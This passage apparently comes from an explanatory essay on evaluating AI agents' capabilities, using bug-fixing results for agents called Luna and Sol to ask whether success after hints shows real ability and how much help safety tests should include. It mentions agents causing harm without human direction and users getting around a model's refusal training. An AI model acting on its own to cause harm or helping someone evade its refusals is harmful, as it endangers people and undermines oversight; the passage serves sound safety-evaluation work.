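Babies, for example, look longer when researchers show them objects that seem to float, as if surprised, even though they drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. They may drop toys only because they control their hands poorly. The experiment doesn't require them to use their hands, and it teaches them nothing about gravity, so their response is good evidence of what they already knew.

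A failure is better evidence of missing competence if it persists after researchers have removed the likely obstacles. Chimpanzees can't produce human speech, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some signs but never mastered the grammar. Firestone concludes that the failure probably reflects a real limit, though a better test might still show otherwise.

In the agent experiments, letting an agent work on one bug at a time removes an obstacle, as does turning a game's grid into text. Bug reports and game rules supply information that the agent would otherwise have to discover. When Luna already had the reports and the lines, its success rose from 43.8 percent in shared runs to 82.9 percent in separate ones. This suggests that it was better at repairing bugs than the shared runs showed, although it also had more computation. Sol's success rose from 4.8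 to 75.3 percent when it had the reports, but that is not similar evidence of a hidden ability to find bugs.

Sol's results also come close to testing whether it really has trouble finding bugs. With the exact lines and a separate run for each bug, it no longer had to search the project or handle many bugs at once. It still fixed only 39.2 percent, compared with 87.3 percent when it also had the reports. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a recognition rate of 0.45, so Sol apparently recognised fewer than half of the faults it could repair, even when looking at the right lines. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because Sol might have noticed a different fault in the same lines, or chosen a reasonable behaviour that the hidden tests did not accept.

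### Does success after a one-line hint count?

One view is that a model has an ability if it succeeds after a one-line hint. The hint takes little effort to write, and the model does the rest. A user may also know things that the model doesn't, such as what the software was supposed to do. Once someone finds a generally useful instruction, others can copy it or a company can build it into a product. Scoring such a model at zero would badly underestimate what people could do with it.

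The main weakness of this view is that a short hint can contain a lot of information. For example, someone has to know the central steps of an olympiad proof to write a 25-word sketch of it. If only an expert could write the hint, the model's success with it doesn't show that a beginner could get the same result from the model.

The opposing view is that a model can't do a task alone if it never comes up with the hint itself. In most software projects, nobody can give an agent a list of undiscovered bugs. An agent that needs such a list may be very good at fixing bugs, but it can't maintain the software unless someone else finds them.

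However, it is hard to show that a model would never come up with the hint itself. It might do so after more attempts, with a different general instruction, or with ideas from another model. On the five largest sets in the software tests, Luna fixed 1.6 percent of the bugs in a single run, but 4.1 percent were fixed in at least one of ten independent runs. An agent that can try every category of security flaw may not need to be told which one to look for.

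The two views are compatible if they are about different abilities. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a user can do with it. For example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model's help even if the model couldn't create it alone. The first view is mainly about what a user can do with the model, and the second is about what the model can do alone.

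### How much help should a safety test include?

A safety assessment may need to consider both, but the right amount of help depends on the risk:

| What the assessor wants to know | Help to include in the test |
|---|---|
| Could a beginner misuse the model? | Hints that a beginner could write, find or copy |
| Could an expert misuse it? | Detailed hints from experts in the field |
| Could an agent cause serious harm without human direction? | No hints about the particular task, but good tools, general instructions and many attempts |
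| Can an organisation rely on an agent to find problems? | Only the information that the agent would have in normal use |

A test without hints can make a model look much less open to misuse than it is, because someone with bad intentions may already know what to look for and need help only with the remaining work. Assessors should also compare the model's result with hints to what the person giving them could do without the model, because an expert's hint might solve most of the hard part of the task.

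Testing an agent with expert hints would overstate the risk of it acting alone, but testing it on a single unaided attempt could understate that risk. The agent may be able to divide up the work, run many attempts or get ideas from other agents. A realistic test should allow this, since none of it requires human direction.

The distinction also matters for defensive uses. A company that already has users' bug reports could reasonably expect an agent like Sol to fix many of them. If it relies on the same agent to find bugs nobody has reported, the result of about 5 percent is more relevant. Even that may be a poor measure of security risk, because an attacker may need only one serious flaw.

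An assessor also needs to know how often a model will attempt something harmful. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests usually makes it less likely to try, without removing the ability. A low rate of harmful behaviour in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence about what the model could do if someone got around its refusals.
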